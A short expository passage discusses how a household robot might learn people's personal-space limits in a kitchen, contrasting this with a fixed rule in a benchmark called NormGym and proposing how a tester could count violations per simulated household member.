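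A safe distance in a kitchen could be easier to learn than the rule in *NormGym* because its purpose is obvious, so a model may guess roughly what it should be. But it could also be harder, because Li and colleagues used one fixed rule for everybody and penalised every violation immediately, whereas Ana and Ben hold different limits and often don't react. A tester can measure the problem by giving the robot demonstrations without corrections and counting how often it breaks each simulated member's limit before learning it. That count must be zero for the universal minimum, starting with the first dinner.
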